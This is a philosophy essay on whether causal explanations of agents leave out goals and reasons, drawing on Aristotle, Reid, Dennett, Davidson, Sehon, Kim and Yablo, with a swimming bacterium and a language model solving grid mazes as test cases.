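# Efficient Causes, Goals and Intentions in Explaining Minds and Artificial Agents

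## Two ways to explain what an agent does

An agent is something that acts. People are the clearest case, but animals count too, and some philosophers and engineers extend the word to bacteria and computer programs. What an agent does can be explained in two familiar ways. A causal explanation names efficient causes, meaning whatever brings a change about, such as a push or a signal. A teleological explanation names a goal, the end for the sake of which the agent acts (*telos* is Greek for "end"). Most people use both without noticing. In the chapter of the *Physics* that the Thomistic Institute reprints as *Selection from Aristotle*, Aristotle gives the example of a man who walks "to be healthy". That explanation names the man's goal, while a causal explanation of the same walk would include his nerves and muscles. Philosophers disagree about how the two explanations fit together, and about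 whether the goal still explains anything once the causal explanation is detailed enough.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a good test case because it is so simple. *How do bacteria know where to swim?*, a page by the German microbiologists' society VAAM, describes how the cell finds the sugar without advance information about where it is. The cell swims in one direction, stops, turns in a random direction and swims again. It swims for longer when the signal around it grows stronger than when the signal weakens or stays level. Its longer swims therefore tend to point up the gradient, and over many swims the cell drifts to the sugar.

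That is an explanation by efficient causes, and it doesn't mention a goal. The teleological explanation, that the cell swims and turns in order to reach food, is much shorter and more general. If the cell started on the other side of the dish, every swim would be different, but the cell would probably still end up near the sugar. Behaviour is usually called goal-directed if it tends towards an outcome and changes when the route to that outcome changes.

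The other test case is an artificial agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B on a series of mazes. Each maze was a square grid written out as text, between 7 and 15 cells on a side, with walls, open cells and one goal cell. At each step the model received the whole grid and answered with up, down, left or right. It moved if the neighbouring cell in that direction was open and stayed where it was if that cell was a wall. An attempt ended when the model reached the goal cell or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route needed.

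We can explain a program's move in a grid maze by its efficient causes or by a goal. In terms of efficient causes, the text of the grid becomes a list of numbers, which pass through layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training, and the result is a word such as LEFT. In terms of a goal, the program went left because a wall blocks the direct route to the goal square and left is the way round. Arghal and colleagues say that talking about goals is useful because it helps to explain and predict what an agent will do. But they point out that a program that keeps missing the square may lack the goal, or may have it and be bad at mazes, and its failures can look the same either way.

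### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle would not have set causes against goals in the first place, because he counted a goal as one kind of cause. A cause, for him, answered a "why?" question, and he thought such questions had four kinds of answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, the making of a bronze statue involves all four:

- The material cause is what the statue consists of, the bronze.
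- The formal cause is what the thing is, here the shape that the bronze takes on.
- The efficient cause is where the change comes from, here the art of bronze-casting.
- The final cause is what the change is for. The sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and pours the metal, all for the sake of the finished statue.

Aristotle thought that the most exact efficient cause of a bronze statue was knowledge of casting, where a modern reader expects the sculptor or the sculptor's hands. Knowledge of casting explains which steps turn a lump of bronze into a statue, and the sculptor's private wishes usually do not. His examples elsewhere are looser. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the artisan, a man who gives advice and the father of a child. *Efficient Causation*, John Grey's review of Tad Schmaltz's history of the idea, adds the heat of a hot stone that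 warms the water around it, and a person's choice to build a house.

Aristotle was responding to an opponent who thought that material and efficient causes were enough. On this view, rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water, and if the rain feeds the corn, that is a coincidence. Teeth might likewise grow sharp at the front and broad at the back by coincidence. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why teeth so regularly grow in the arrangement that suits the animal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this is not a proof. Aristotle infers final causes as the best explanation of a regularity, so his argument depends on there being no rival explanation, and natural selection has since become one.

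### How "efficient cause" changed its meaning

The use of "cause" has changed in two separate ways since Aristotle. Philosophers came to use the word for the efficient cause alone, and natural scientists came to picture the efficient cause as one piece of matter passing motion to another.

The meaning of "cause" narrowed in the seventeenth century. *Efficient Cause as Paradigm?* (Hamid, 2021) describes how the scholastics, the university philosophers of Aristotle's tradition, had used the word for anything that explains, while the mechanical philosophers restricted it to what explains by acting. Agents still counted as causes at this stage. Hamid's examples are God creating the world, a builder building a house and one ball setting another in motion. Historians disagree about who began the shift. Several point to the Jesuit Francisco Suárez, who in 1597 defined a cause as a principle that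 "flows" being into something else, which sounds like an efficient cause. Hamid argues that Suárez meant the definition to cover all four causes and that his early readers took it that way. On this account, the change reached the scholastics only with Johann Clauberg, who was trying to fit Aristotle's scheme to Descartes's theory of substance. The older reading has some support, since Suárez did write that the definition suits the efficient cause best.

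The picture of matter passing on motion owes most to Descartes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), he held that matter is essentially inactive, and *The Origins of a Modern View of Causation* says he reduced all natural change to the movement of matter from place to place. If matter cannot start motion, a ball that strikes another ball can only pass on motion it received. The ball is a passive cause, meaning an efficient cause that only passes on an influence from something earlier. The motion had to come from outside matter, and Descartes held that God supplied a certain quantity of it at the beginning.

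Michael Ruse, writing in Bernáth and Kodaj's *Teleology* (2023), calls this a change of metaphor, from the world as an organism to the world as a machine. The physicist Robert Boyle compared the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, whose little statues perform on the hour without anyone pulling strings. Ruse argues that scientists kept the idea of mechanism but dropped the idea that the machine, like a clock, has a purpose, at least for lifeless things. Purpose was harder to drop for living bodies, and Boyle still allowed naturalists to work out what an animal's organs are for.

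Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher writing in 1788, drew a very different conclusion from the passivity of matter. If matter only passes things on, then strictly speaking it causes nothing. *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (Reid, 2004, modernised by Jonathan Bennett) uses "cause" in its strict sense to mean something that produces a change through its own active power. When a thing changes, either it changed itself, and was active, or something else changed it, and it was passive. *Active Power in General* (Reid, 2004, also modernised by Bennett) adds that active power probably requires will and understanding.

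Reid gives the example of a compass needle that swings when someone brings a magnet near. A sailor thinks that the magnet moved it. A follower of Descartes thinks that an invisible stream of fine matter pushed it. A Newtonian looks for the stream, finds no evidence of one and settles for the law by which such needles move. Reid sides with the Newtonian but adds that a law is not a cause either, any more than the rules of navigation steer a ship. On his view, physics could therefore find every law of nature without finding one efficient cause.

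His argument for tying power to will is weaker than the illustration. It starts from the claim that people get their only clear idea of power from their own voluntary efforts. That may be true, but the source of an idea does not determine what else it applies to. David Hume had already given a quite different account, in which causation amounts to one kind of event regularly following another. Grey observes that this account sets aside the question of which things are active and which are passive.

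Reid and Bruiger have similar outlooks but use "efficient cause" in opposite ways, which can confuse a modern reader. Reid's efficient causes are agents. In *Can Science Explain Consciousness?*, Bruiger (2017) uses the term for processes that passively transmit an influence through a system, and contrasts them with agents, which initiate change. The safest usage is the broad one, in which an efficient cause is anything that brings a change about. A passive cause then only hands on what it received, while an active cause contributes some power of its own. These definitions leave open whether any active causes exist.

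### Purpose and aboutness

"Intention" and "intentionality" are also easy to confuse. An intention is something that a person means to do. Intentionality, in the sense that philosophers take from Franz Brentano, is the property of being about something, as a belief or a map is. Both words go back to the Latin *intendere*, which, as Bruiger notes, can mean either "to mean" or "to intend". Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalized Brentano's word to distinguish the two. He also gave a rough test for aboutness in language, which is whether a true report can become false when one name is replaced with another name for the same thing. For example, someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, although the evening star is Venus.

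Purpose and aboutness can occur separately. A thought of a chair is about a chair even if the thinker has no plans for it. Aristotle's teeth are for biting, and they are not about anything. (Bruiger would like to reunite the two, by treating aboutness as a connection that an agent makes for its own reasons.)

An intentional explanation is a kind of teleological explanation that accounts for an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. "The teeth grow sharp for biting" is teleological but not intentional, because it gives a purpose without attributing a belief to anyone. The same is true of Aristotle's account of the statue, which refers to the art of casting and not to the sculptor's beliefs. "She turned on the light because she wanted to read" is intentional because it combines a goal with the agent's view of how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*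 traces this pattern to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Intentional explanations also depend on how the action is described. If turning on the light happens to alert a burglar, she has alerted the burglar, but not intentionally.

An intentional explanation can also be a causal one. On the standard theory of action, which grew out of Davidson's work, an action is intentional because the agent's beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. A minority of philosophers reject that theory and hold that reasons explain actions without causing them.

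The teleological explanation that the bacterium "swims in order to reach food" sounds reasonable, but the intentional explanation that it "believes that there is food ahead" sounds much less so. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers have made such cases harder than necessary by starting from human intentional action and then struggling to say anything positive about simpler agents.

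### Dennett's three stances

Dennett proposed a way of sorting these explanations that does not require first settling what is really going on inside the system. He imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who takes the physical stance predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energy through the circuits until a move comes out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but was hopeless in practice for a chess computer. The physical stance is most useful when something goes wrong. For example, a player does not need to understand the program to predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing.

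From the design stance, the player assumes that each part of the machine works as designed. This is how people predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the machine will make the most rational move, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information about the board. Intentional predictions take the least work but are the most likely to be wrong. Predictions from either stance fail if a part breaks, but an intentional prediction also fails if a weakness in the program leads it to a poor move.

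Applied to the two test cases, the stances look like this:

| Stance | Bacterium | Grid program |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chemistry in and around the cell determines when it turns | Electrical states in the chips determine which word comes out |
| Design | The parts for sensing and swimming do their jobs, so a stronger signal means a longer swim | The program works as built, so a readable grid yields one of four moves |
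| Intentional | It wants food and has information that conditions are improving, so it carries on | It wants the goal square and knows where the walls are, so it takes the shortest route |

Dennett says explicitly that the design stance depends on function, and that function is a teleological notion. The design stance therefore involves goals, as the intentional stance does, and only the physical stance does without them. The intentional stance differs from the other two in bringing in beliefs.

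For Dennett, an intentional system is one whose behaviour somebody can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Whether a chess computer really has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction. The choice of stance is practical, and an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman may each take a different stance towards the same machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most defenders of the standard theory of action hold that such ascriptions are appropriate only if the agent has the right internal states with the right contents. A chess player can ignore this disagreement, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a goal explains the move or is only a handy summary of it.

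### Three separate questions

Arguments about agents often conflate three questions, although answering one does not answer the others. The questions are whether an account in terms of efficient causes is complete, whether the parts of a system must have goals of their own, and whether a system can originate anything.

"Complete" is ambiguous, because an account may list everything that caused a movement without explaining why the movement suits its outcome. *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) defends a position of this sort, accepting that mechanism is complete but keeping teleological explanation because it tracks a different regularity. On this view, a causal explanation relies on a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, while a teleological explanation relies on a stable relation between a goal and the means to it.

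Suppose the causal explanation of the bacterium's swimming leaves out that the swimming is for reaching food. That goal may belong to the cell as a whole. It does not follow that any molecule inside the cell has a goal, or that the cell is the first cause of its swimming, since every turn it makes may have an earlier cause.

The chess computer shows the same independence for the question about parts. Dennett points out that a designer may divide the program into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, each with its own task. Even if nobody could understand the machine without thinking of its parts this way, one could still in principle trace the input energy through the circuits to the printed move, and no strategy-generator would have started a chain of causes.

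The question about origins requires distinguishing a first cause, which nothing earlier caused, from an initiating cause, which starts a process from within a system but may itself have earlier causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that nearly everyone agrees that agents initiate their actions. The dispute is over what initiating an action requires. On the standard theory, it is enough that the agent's own intention, or its beliefs and desires, caused the movement, and these can have earlier causes. Some critics think it requires a power that belongs to the agent and does not reduce to events inside it, a view called agent causation.

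Originating causes and having goals are independent. Dennett mentions in passing a "randomizer" that runs on radium. Suppose the computer that runs the grid program had one, and each radioactive decay picked the next move. If nothing earlier causes the decays, chains of causes would begin inside the machine, but the program would gain no goal and would reach the square less often than before. Reid would not have counted it as an agent, because he wanted a power that works through will and understanding. A person could also have goals without originating any causes. Joseph Priestley, whom Reid quotes as an opponent, thought that people only take themselves for the initiating causes of their actions and are really instruments in the hand of God. Aristotle's walker could be such an instrument and still be walking for the sake of his health.

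## Arguments that a causal account leaves out goals and reasons

### Bruiger's contrast of agent and patient

Aristotle's walker could have a goal without originating anything, but Bruiger ties the two together. Bruiger wants to show that science cannot explain consciousness as long as it deals only in efficient causes. The argument starts from an old distinction between an agent, which acts, and a patient, which undergoes what something else does to it. Bruiger thinks that natural science since the seventeenth century has described a world of patients. The argument has roughly seven steps:

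1. An efficient cause passes on energy, force or motion that came from outside the system, and it has no goal.
2. An agent initiates change, using its own energy for its own reasons.
3. So a description that presents something only as an efficient cause does not present it as an agent.
4. A description in terms of efficient causes alone presents everything in this way.
5. So such a description contains no agent.
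6. Living things are agents, and their experience comes from what they do as agents.
7. So a description in terms of efficient causes alone leaves out something true of living things, and it cannot explain their experience.

The reasoning is sound as far as the fifth step, but only because Bruiger uses "efficient cause" for passive causes. In the broad sense of the term, a woman who decides to stand up may be both an efficient cause of her standing up and an agent. Bruiger would then have to show that every cause a scientist can describe is a passive one. (Bruiger also argues that a chain of passive causes needs a first cause to start it, but that is a separate argument.)

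A description can also cover something without mentioning it. A list of the position of every brick in a street never mentions a house, but a patient reader could work out from it where the houses are. A causal description might cover agents in the same way. Bruiger agrees that an organism is both agent and patient, and that a causal and an intentional description can fit the same physical system, but argues that the causal description would miss the organism's "intentional connections".

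### Connections made for a reason

Bruiger uses "intentional connection" to mean a link that an agent makes for a reason. It may join a symbol to its meaning, the current state of things to a later one, or one such link to another. It can be entirely internal, and the agent need not be conscious of it. Bruiger compares it to the link a mathematician makes by letting *x* stand for some quantity, which holds only because the mathematician made it and has a use for it.

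Bruiger thinks nervous systems link signals to meanings in much the same way. When a swatter comes down on a fly, a signal from the fly's eyes sets off its escape. Physically, one event triggers another. But the swatter also means danger to the fly, whose survival is at stake and which can act to protect itself. The fly does not have to think or feel anything for this to be true.

This adds something to the bare causal account, because it explains why the signal leads to escape and not, say, to feeding. But Bruiger traces the fly's reasons to natural selection, in which flies that reacted this way survived. That looks like more efficient causes, spread over a longer time. Several theories try to explain goals in terms of such histories, and if one of them succeeds, a causal account that goes back far enough would include the fly's reasons.

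Bruiger compares the two descriptions to software and hardware. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect to which and what the connections are for. On Bruiger's view, neither hardware nor software causes the other. The designers' intentions account for both, and the hardware "underwrites" what the software does. Likewise, evolution accounts for both the brain and the mind, and neither causes the other.

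The comparison shows how one system can have two correct descriptions, but it gives less support to the idea that the physical description is missing a cause. When a chess computer takes a queen, an electrical account of the machine doesn't mention the queen and is useless to the opponent, but it includes everything that made the move happen. Bruiger also accepts, in the same paper, that processes in a virtual machine (a machine that exists as running software) can cause physical effects, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that mind and brain do not cause each other. The comparison is also limited by Bruiger's view that a computer is not an agent, since its commands are the programmer's and make no difference to the computer.

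Bruiger accepts that efficient causes alone might explain an organism's behaviour, although ignoring the organism's reasons would severely limit how well anyone understood it. Someone could follow the chemistry behind every turn the bacterium makes and never notice that the turns tend to bring it to food. But Bruiger holds that experience comes from the organism as an agent with reasons, not as a physical system.

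The claim about experience is the bolder of the two and has less support. Bruiger says that intentional connections also underlie unconscious processes, and that they are necessary for experience but not sufficient. Describing all of an organism's reasons would therefore still not explain why it feels anything. To explain that, Bruiger further proposes that the brain presents the world to itself as a kind of virtual reality so that an executive function can monitor it. But if experience is hard to explain even when goals are included, its absence from a purely causal account is weak evidence that goals are what the account lacks.

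### Davidson's reply that reasons are causes

Bruiger assumes that acting for a reason is different from responding to an efficient cause. Many philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s argued for this view. *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) presents their argument that a person's reasons are conceptually connected to her actions. For example, part of what it means to want a drink is that one tends to reach for one. Hume held that a cause and its effect have no such connection, so reasons seem not to be causes.

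Donald Davidson answered in 1963 that causation relates events, however people describe them. If a spark caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the spark still caused the fire. A conceptual link between two descriptions therefore doesn't rule out a causal link between the events described.

Davidson also argued that reasons must be causes, because someone can have two reasons to do something and act on only one. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Either reason would make the trip sensible. On Davidson's account, meeting Carol is the reason why she went because that reason caused her to go. The course notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* explain that he took a reason to be a pair of mental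 states: a favourable attitude to some kind of action, and a belief that this action is of that kind.

If Davidson is right, a list of efficient causes can include Amelie's wish to see Carol. The wish can be an efficient cause even if it was itself caused, perhaps by a letter from Carol. Bruiger's fourth step then fails, because the same item on the list can be both an efficient cause and somebody's reason.

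Some philosophers reply that the list still leaves out Amelie. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, quotes two of them. David Velleman complains that in Davidson's story the person is only the arena in which reasons cause intentions and intentions cause movements. Jennifer Hornsby says it is not a story of agency at all. This "disappearing agent" objection is close to Bruiger's argument, although it attacks a theory that already includes beliefs and desires. Barry answers that the causes are events such as forming an intention, which nobody can describe without referring to the person who forms it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele adds that the agent is the human being who acts, so we need not look for a part of the mind that plays the agent's role.

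These answers put Amelie back on the list, but they don't say what makes a movement hers, since she is also involved when anxiety makes her hands shake. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* raises this objection to the causal theory and then tries to repair the theory. On its account, a movement counts as the whole agent's if the part that caused it has the function of serving the agent's ends. The account still relies on causes, as Davidson's does, but it uses ends to distinguish the causes that make a movement the agent's from those that don't.

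### The climber

Davidson himself gave the best-known case of a reason causing the right movement in the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not let go intentionally or perform any action at all.

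The chain can also go wrong later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Roderick Chisholm's example of a nephew who drives to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he drives the car, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call both kinds of case deviant causal chains. To deal with them, causal theorists must say that the reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and then explain what that way is without tacitly assuming that somebody is in control.

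Davidson doubted that anyone could do this. He suggested that the theory gives necessary conditions for action but not sufficient ones. Later defenders have been more hopeful. Barry thinks these cases lack guidance, because events do not unfold as the intention specifies. Suppose the climber had meant to wait until the other man found a foothold. A deliberate release would have come later, but an attack of nerves would have loosened his hand just as soon.

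Guidance of this sort is very close to goal-directed, since the movement changes when the route to the outcome changes. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, therefore proposes that philosophers stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from control. But starting from control does not obviously mean giving up causal explanation, since an engineer can explain by efficient causes how a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The climber case shows that "a reason caused it" is too crude, but it leaves open whether a better causal account would need to mention goals.

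### Goal explanations without causes

Other philosophers reject the idea that goals explain behaviour by causing it. Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), held that to explain behaviour by its goal is to say that it happened because the goal required it. For example, a cat crouches because, in that garden, it has to crouch to get near the bird. Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether laws that mention no goals underlie such explanations. He also denied that an intention is a separate event that precedes and causes an action, because someone who never acted on an "intention", though nothing prevented them, would not really have one.

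George Wilson and Scott Sehon developed this approach after Davidson. As Barry describes Wilson's version, a person who wants something has a potential objective, and a belief about how to get it gives her a plan. If she then acts because of that want and belief, she acts in order to reach the objective. This "because" is not meant causally. In *Teleological Realism*, Sehon (2005) argues more generally that everyday explanations of behaviour cite the goal it was directed towards rather than an earlier state that caused it.

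According to *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges such an explanation by asking whether the behaviour was a suitable way to reach the goal, given the agent's situation and beliefs, and whether the goal is of value to the agent. These facts must also support claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, if Amelie travelled in order to meet Carol, then other things being equal, she would have gone to Boston had Carol been there.

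This gives the non-causalists an answer to Davidson. Wilson and Sehon can say that Amelie's trip was directed at meeting Carol, not Steve, and that this is a basic fact about it. Carl Ginet's answer does not need basic facts about goals. He says that Amelie, while travelling, intended to meet Carol by making the trip. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds another answer in the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright. Capraru, who defends the causal theory, accepts that the two-reasons case no longer settles the matter.

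One difficulty for Sehon is saying what makes a goal explanation true. Suppose Joe turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, he was probably trying to scare the cat. But the reviewer points out that he might still have done it to annoy his wife when she was home, with scaring the cat as a fallback. Sehon answers that facts about goals need no further facts to make them true, and that the facts about what Joe would have done depend on them. This is consistent, but a causal theorist can at least suggest that the two cases differ in which desire caused him to turn up the radio.

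#### Norm and the Martians

Mele's challenge to the non-causal view also concerns what moves the body. In his example, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention, paralyse him and move his body up the ladder with electrical jolts. They would stop controlling him if he showed any sign of changing his mind. Norm's movements suit his goal, he values that goal, and the required claims about what he would have done in other circumstances seem to hold, so on Sehon's account he is climbing the ladder. Mele thinks that Norm isn't doing anything, because the Martians are moving him.

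Sehon accepts that Norm is acting. He says that if Norm had been about to shoot someone, we would hold him fully responsible. He also describes Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors fit one device that detects when she is about to move the finger and another that moves it as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions. The reviewer disagrees about Jane, and replies to the point about responsibility that if we don't think Norm pulled the trigger, we won't hold him responsible for the shot.

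Sehon's verdict on Jane is plausible, but perhaps not because of his theory. Jane seems to be acting because her device reliably carries her intentions to her finger, as a nerve would. The Martian case is more troubling because the Martians could decide to stop. The device's reliability and the Martians' ability to stop are both facts about causes. Sehon also grants that Norm is not acting if the Martians move him before he has thought of the ladder, because he would be baffled to find himself climbing. The reviewer finds bafflement a poor test, since people deep in thought are sometimes surprised to find they have walked to the kitchen, though they walked there for a reason.

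Barry argues that deviant causal chains are as much a problem for non-causalists as for causalists. Whenever a goal causes a result in the wrong way, the goal also explains the result in the wrong way. In one of his examples, Andy, a terrible basketball player, throws the ball wildly, intending by that very throw to score. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which starts a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy had the right intention throughout, but he did not score intentionally. Ginet could reply that his condition was only meant to say when someone does one thing *in order to* do another, and Andy did throw in order to score. The reply is fair, but Ginet would still need an account of what it is to succeed intentionally, and it seems that account would have to include the ball's causal route to the hoop.

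Capraru raises a more general problem. People often do what they have reason to do, and anyone who knows their reasons can often predict what they will do. This match is unsurprising if reasons cause actions, but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that people don't even try to do things that serve none of their objectives. Capraru finds this unsatisfying, and it does seem to restate what needs explaining. The argument from coincidence makes it likely that reasons are among the causes of actions. It doesn't show that being a cause is *what makes* something the reason for an action, which Capraru treats as a separate claim.

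### Kim's exclusion argument

A causal theorist has to explain how a wish can affect a body that already works by physical causes. Davidson thought that each mental event is also a physical event. He also thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Fitz and Gumm (2010), in *Anomalous Monism*, name Jaegwon Kim among the best-known critics of this combination. Kim suspected that on Davidson's theory an event moves the body because of its physical properties, and that its being a wish makes no difference.

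Kim turned this suspicion into an argument against the view that mental states depend on the brain without being identical to brain states. Suppose Amelie's wish to talk to Carol seems to make her hand reach for the phone.

1. *Dependence.* Amelie's wish depends on her physical state, so the wish could not have been different unless something physical had been different too.
2. *Distinctness.* The wish is not the same thing as the brain state that it depends on.
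3. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. Her hand's movement therefore has one, presumably the brain state.
4. *Exclusion.* If an event has one sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else causes it at that time, unless the event is overdetermined. An example of overdetermination is a man's death when two bullets hit him at once and either would have killed him.
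5. *No general overdetermination.* Actions are not all like that death.
6. So Amelie's wish does not cause her hand to move.

Kim wanted to avoid this conclusion because he thought that wishes obviously cause movements, so he took the argument as a reason to give up distinctness where possible. In his view, a belief or desire is whatever state does a certain job, such as turning the sight of rain into a search for an umbrella. If a brain state does that job in Amelie, it is her belief. He thought that this would not work for the felt quality of pain or of seeing red, which cannot be defined by a job. Like Bruiger, he thought that a physical account can explain behaviour but not the felt side of experience. But Bruiger thinks that experience is something the organism does, while Kim feared that its felt qualities have no effects.

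Exclusion is the easiest premise to doubt. It is convincing for the bullets because either could have hit without the other, but Amelie's wish and her brain state are not independent in this way. When a crowd breaks a footbridge, nobody thinks that the weight of the crowd competes with the weights of the people in it. Kim could accept this example, because the crowd's weight is the sum of the people's weights, and he recommends the same sort of identity for beliefs. The harder question is whether two causes can be different and still not compete.

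### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that mental states can cause actions even when brain states are enough to cause them. His example is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red was not a cause. But its being red is the better candidate for the cause, since the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at a crimson triangle and would have ignored a blue one. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means that it should include what the effect needed and little else. Being scarlet is a way of being red, so neither excludes the other as a cause. He proposed that a brain state is related to a mental state in a similar way.

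The pigeon example is a good reason to prefer some higher-level explanations, which could be tested by repainting the triangle. The bacterium is another example. Its longer swims depend on a signal growing stronger, and hardly at all on which individual molecules produce that signal. A list of the molecules would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that others would have had the same effect.

It is less clear that Yablo's reply defeats Kim. Capraru divides theories of causation into those on which causes *produce* their effects and those on which causation consists of correlations, including correlations with what would have happened otherwise. Red has a strong claim to be the cause if a cause is what makes a difference to whether the effect happens. But if a cause is what produces the effect, Kim can say that light from a scarlet surface produced it, and that "red" is only a more useful way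 to report that cause.

Proportionality also needs some limit. If the pigeon pecks at seeds too, then "the triangle was red or there was a seed" fits its behaviour even better than "the triangle was red", but nobody would call that either-or condition the cause of this peck. And the analogy with the mind is loose, because scarlet and crimson are different colours, whereas two brain states that amount to the same wish need not differ in anything to do with wishing.

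*A macro agent and its actions* tries to settle such a question by calculation. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated creature that catches falling blocks of two sizes and avoids blocks of two other sizes, with 97.7% accuracy. At the higher level, its control system has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. At the lower level, it consists of 72 simple logic gates, which update four times for every update of the larger units. The researchers measured how much a system's present state constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. This measure, which comes from integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness, was greater for the larger units than for the gates. When the researchers traced the creature's actions back to their causes, events among the gates accounted for parts of an action, but only the higher level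 supplied a cause of the whole action.

This is a precise version of Yablo's idea, but it won't persuade someone who shares Kim's view of causation. The gates are deterministic, so together they determine every move the creature makes. Albantakis and colleagues also built the gates to imitate the larger units, so the higher-level description naturally fits. They show that, under one exact definition of a cause, the smallest parts need not have all the causal power. Whether to adopt that definition depends on the same dispute between Yablo's and Kim's views of causation.

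Even if Yablo is right, his reply does not bring in goals, so it leaves open what the pigeon was pecking for. Redness is an efficient cause of the peck, though a less specific one than scarlet. If Amelie's wish is related to her brain as redness is to scarlet, then the wish is also an efficient cause, as Davidson said.

### When the two explanations compete

In a 1989 paper on mechanism and purpose, Kim also proposed that two explanations of an event exclude each other only if each is complete and they are independent. By that test, a typical goal explanation doesn't compete with a causal one. It isn't complete, because "to meet Carol" doesn't explain how Amelie's legs carried her to the train. If Davidson or Capraru is right, it isn't independent either, because its truth depends partly on what caused her to go. On a view like Sehon's, however, goal explanations are independent of causal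 ones. He avoids a conflict between them by saying that they answer different questions.

Particular explanations can still conflict. The climber's companion might think that the climber let go in order to save himself. That explanation is false if nervousness loosened his grip. Finding that his grip loosened from *some* physical cause would not refute it, since a deliberate release has physical causes too.

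Psychologists have also found clashes of this kind in experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments in which people explained their behaviour by reasons they could not have acted on. Some readers concluded that explanations by reasons are not causal at all. Nisbett and Wilson disagreed. They thought that people work out their reasons by interpreting themselves and often identify the real causes. Critics have found serious problems with the research methods, but the logic is sound. If a causal finding can show that someone has given the wrong reason, then giving a reason must involve a claim about causes.

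The same applies to the program in the maze. Suppose it goes left at a wall, and someone says it did so to get round the wall. That explanation is wrong if the program would have answered LEFT to any grid, even though the move was a good one. If its answer depended on where the wall and the goal square were, the explanation may be right, and the fact that arithmetic produced the answer is no evidence against it.

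## Arguments about whether an agent can be a first cause

Suppose Amelie traveled to Chicago because she wanted to see Carol. Something presumably caused her to want this, perhaps a letter from Carol, and something caused Carol to write the letter. If every cause has an earlier cause, Amelie may seem to be only a link in a chain that goes back to long before she was born. Some philosophers reply that people do start new chains of causes.

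### The stone, the staff and the hand

Aristotle gives the best-known chain of this kind in *Physics*, Book VIII. A staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Aristotle thinks the man moves the stone more truly than the staff does, since he could push it without the staff, but the staff could not push it without him. He also argues that the series must end in something that moves other things but is not moved by anything else. An infinite series has no first member, so nothing in it would have any motion of its own to pass on.

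The argument works best for causes that act at the same time. The staff pushes only while the hand pushes it, so a longer staff, even an infinitely long one, would not explain why the stone moves. Medieval philosophers contrasted this with a family line, in which a man can father a child after his own father has died. It is much less obvious that such a series needs a first member. Aristotle held that there has always been motion, and that the first mover keeps it going.

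Aristotle denied that anything can move itself as a whole, because it would have to give and receive the same change at once, like a teacher who is still learning the lesson he is teaching. He concluded that a self-mover must have one part that causes motion without undergoing it, and another part that undergoes it. This applies to a man who seems to be the first cause in a series because he moves himself.

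The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains how Aristotle applied the idea of an unmoved mover to animals. An animal perceives something it desires, which heats its body, and the heat sets off the processes that move its limbs. The perceiving is the unmoved mover because it is an activity of the soul, which Aristotle thought does not undergo motion. An unmoved mover in this sense can still have an earlier cause, since food normally has to be present for an animal to perceive it.

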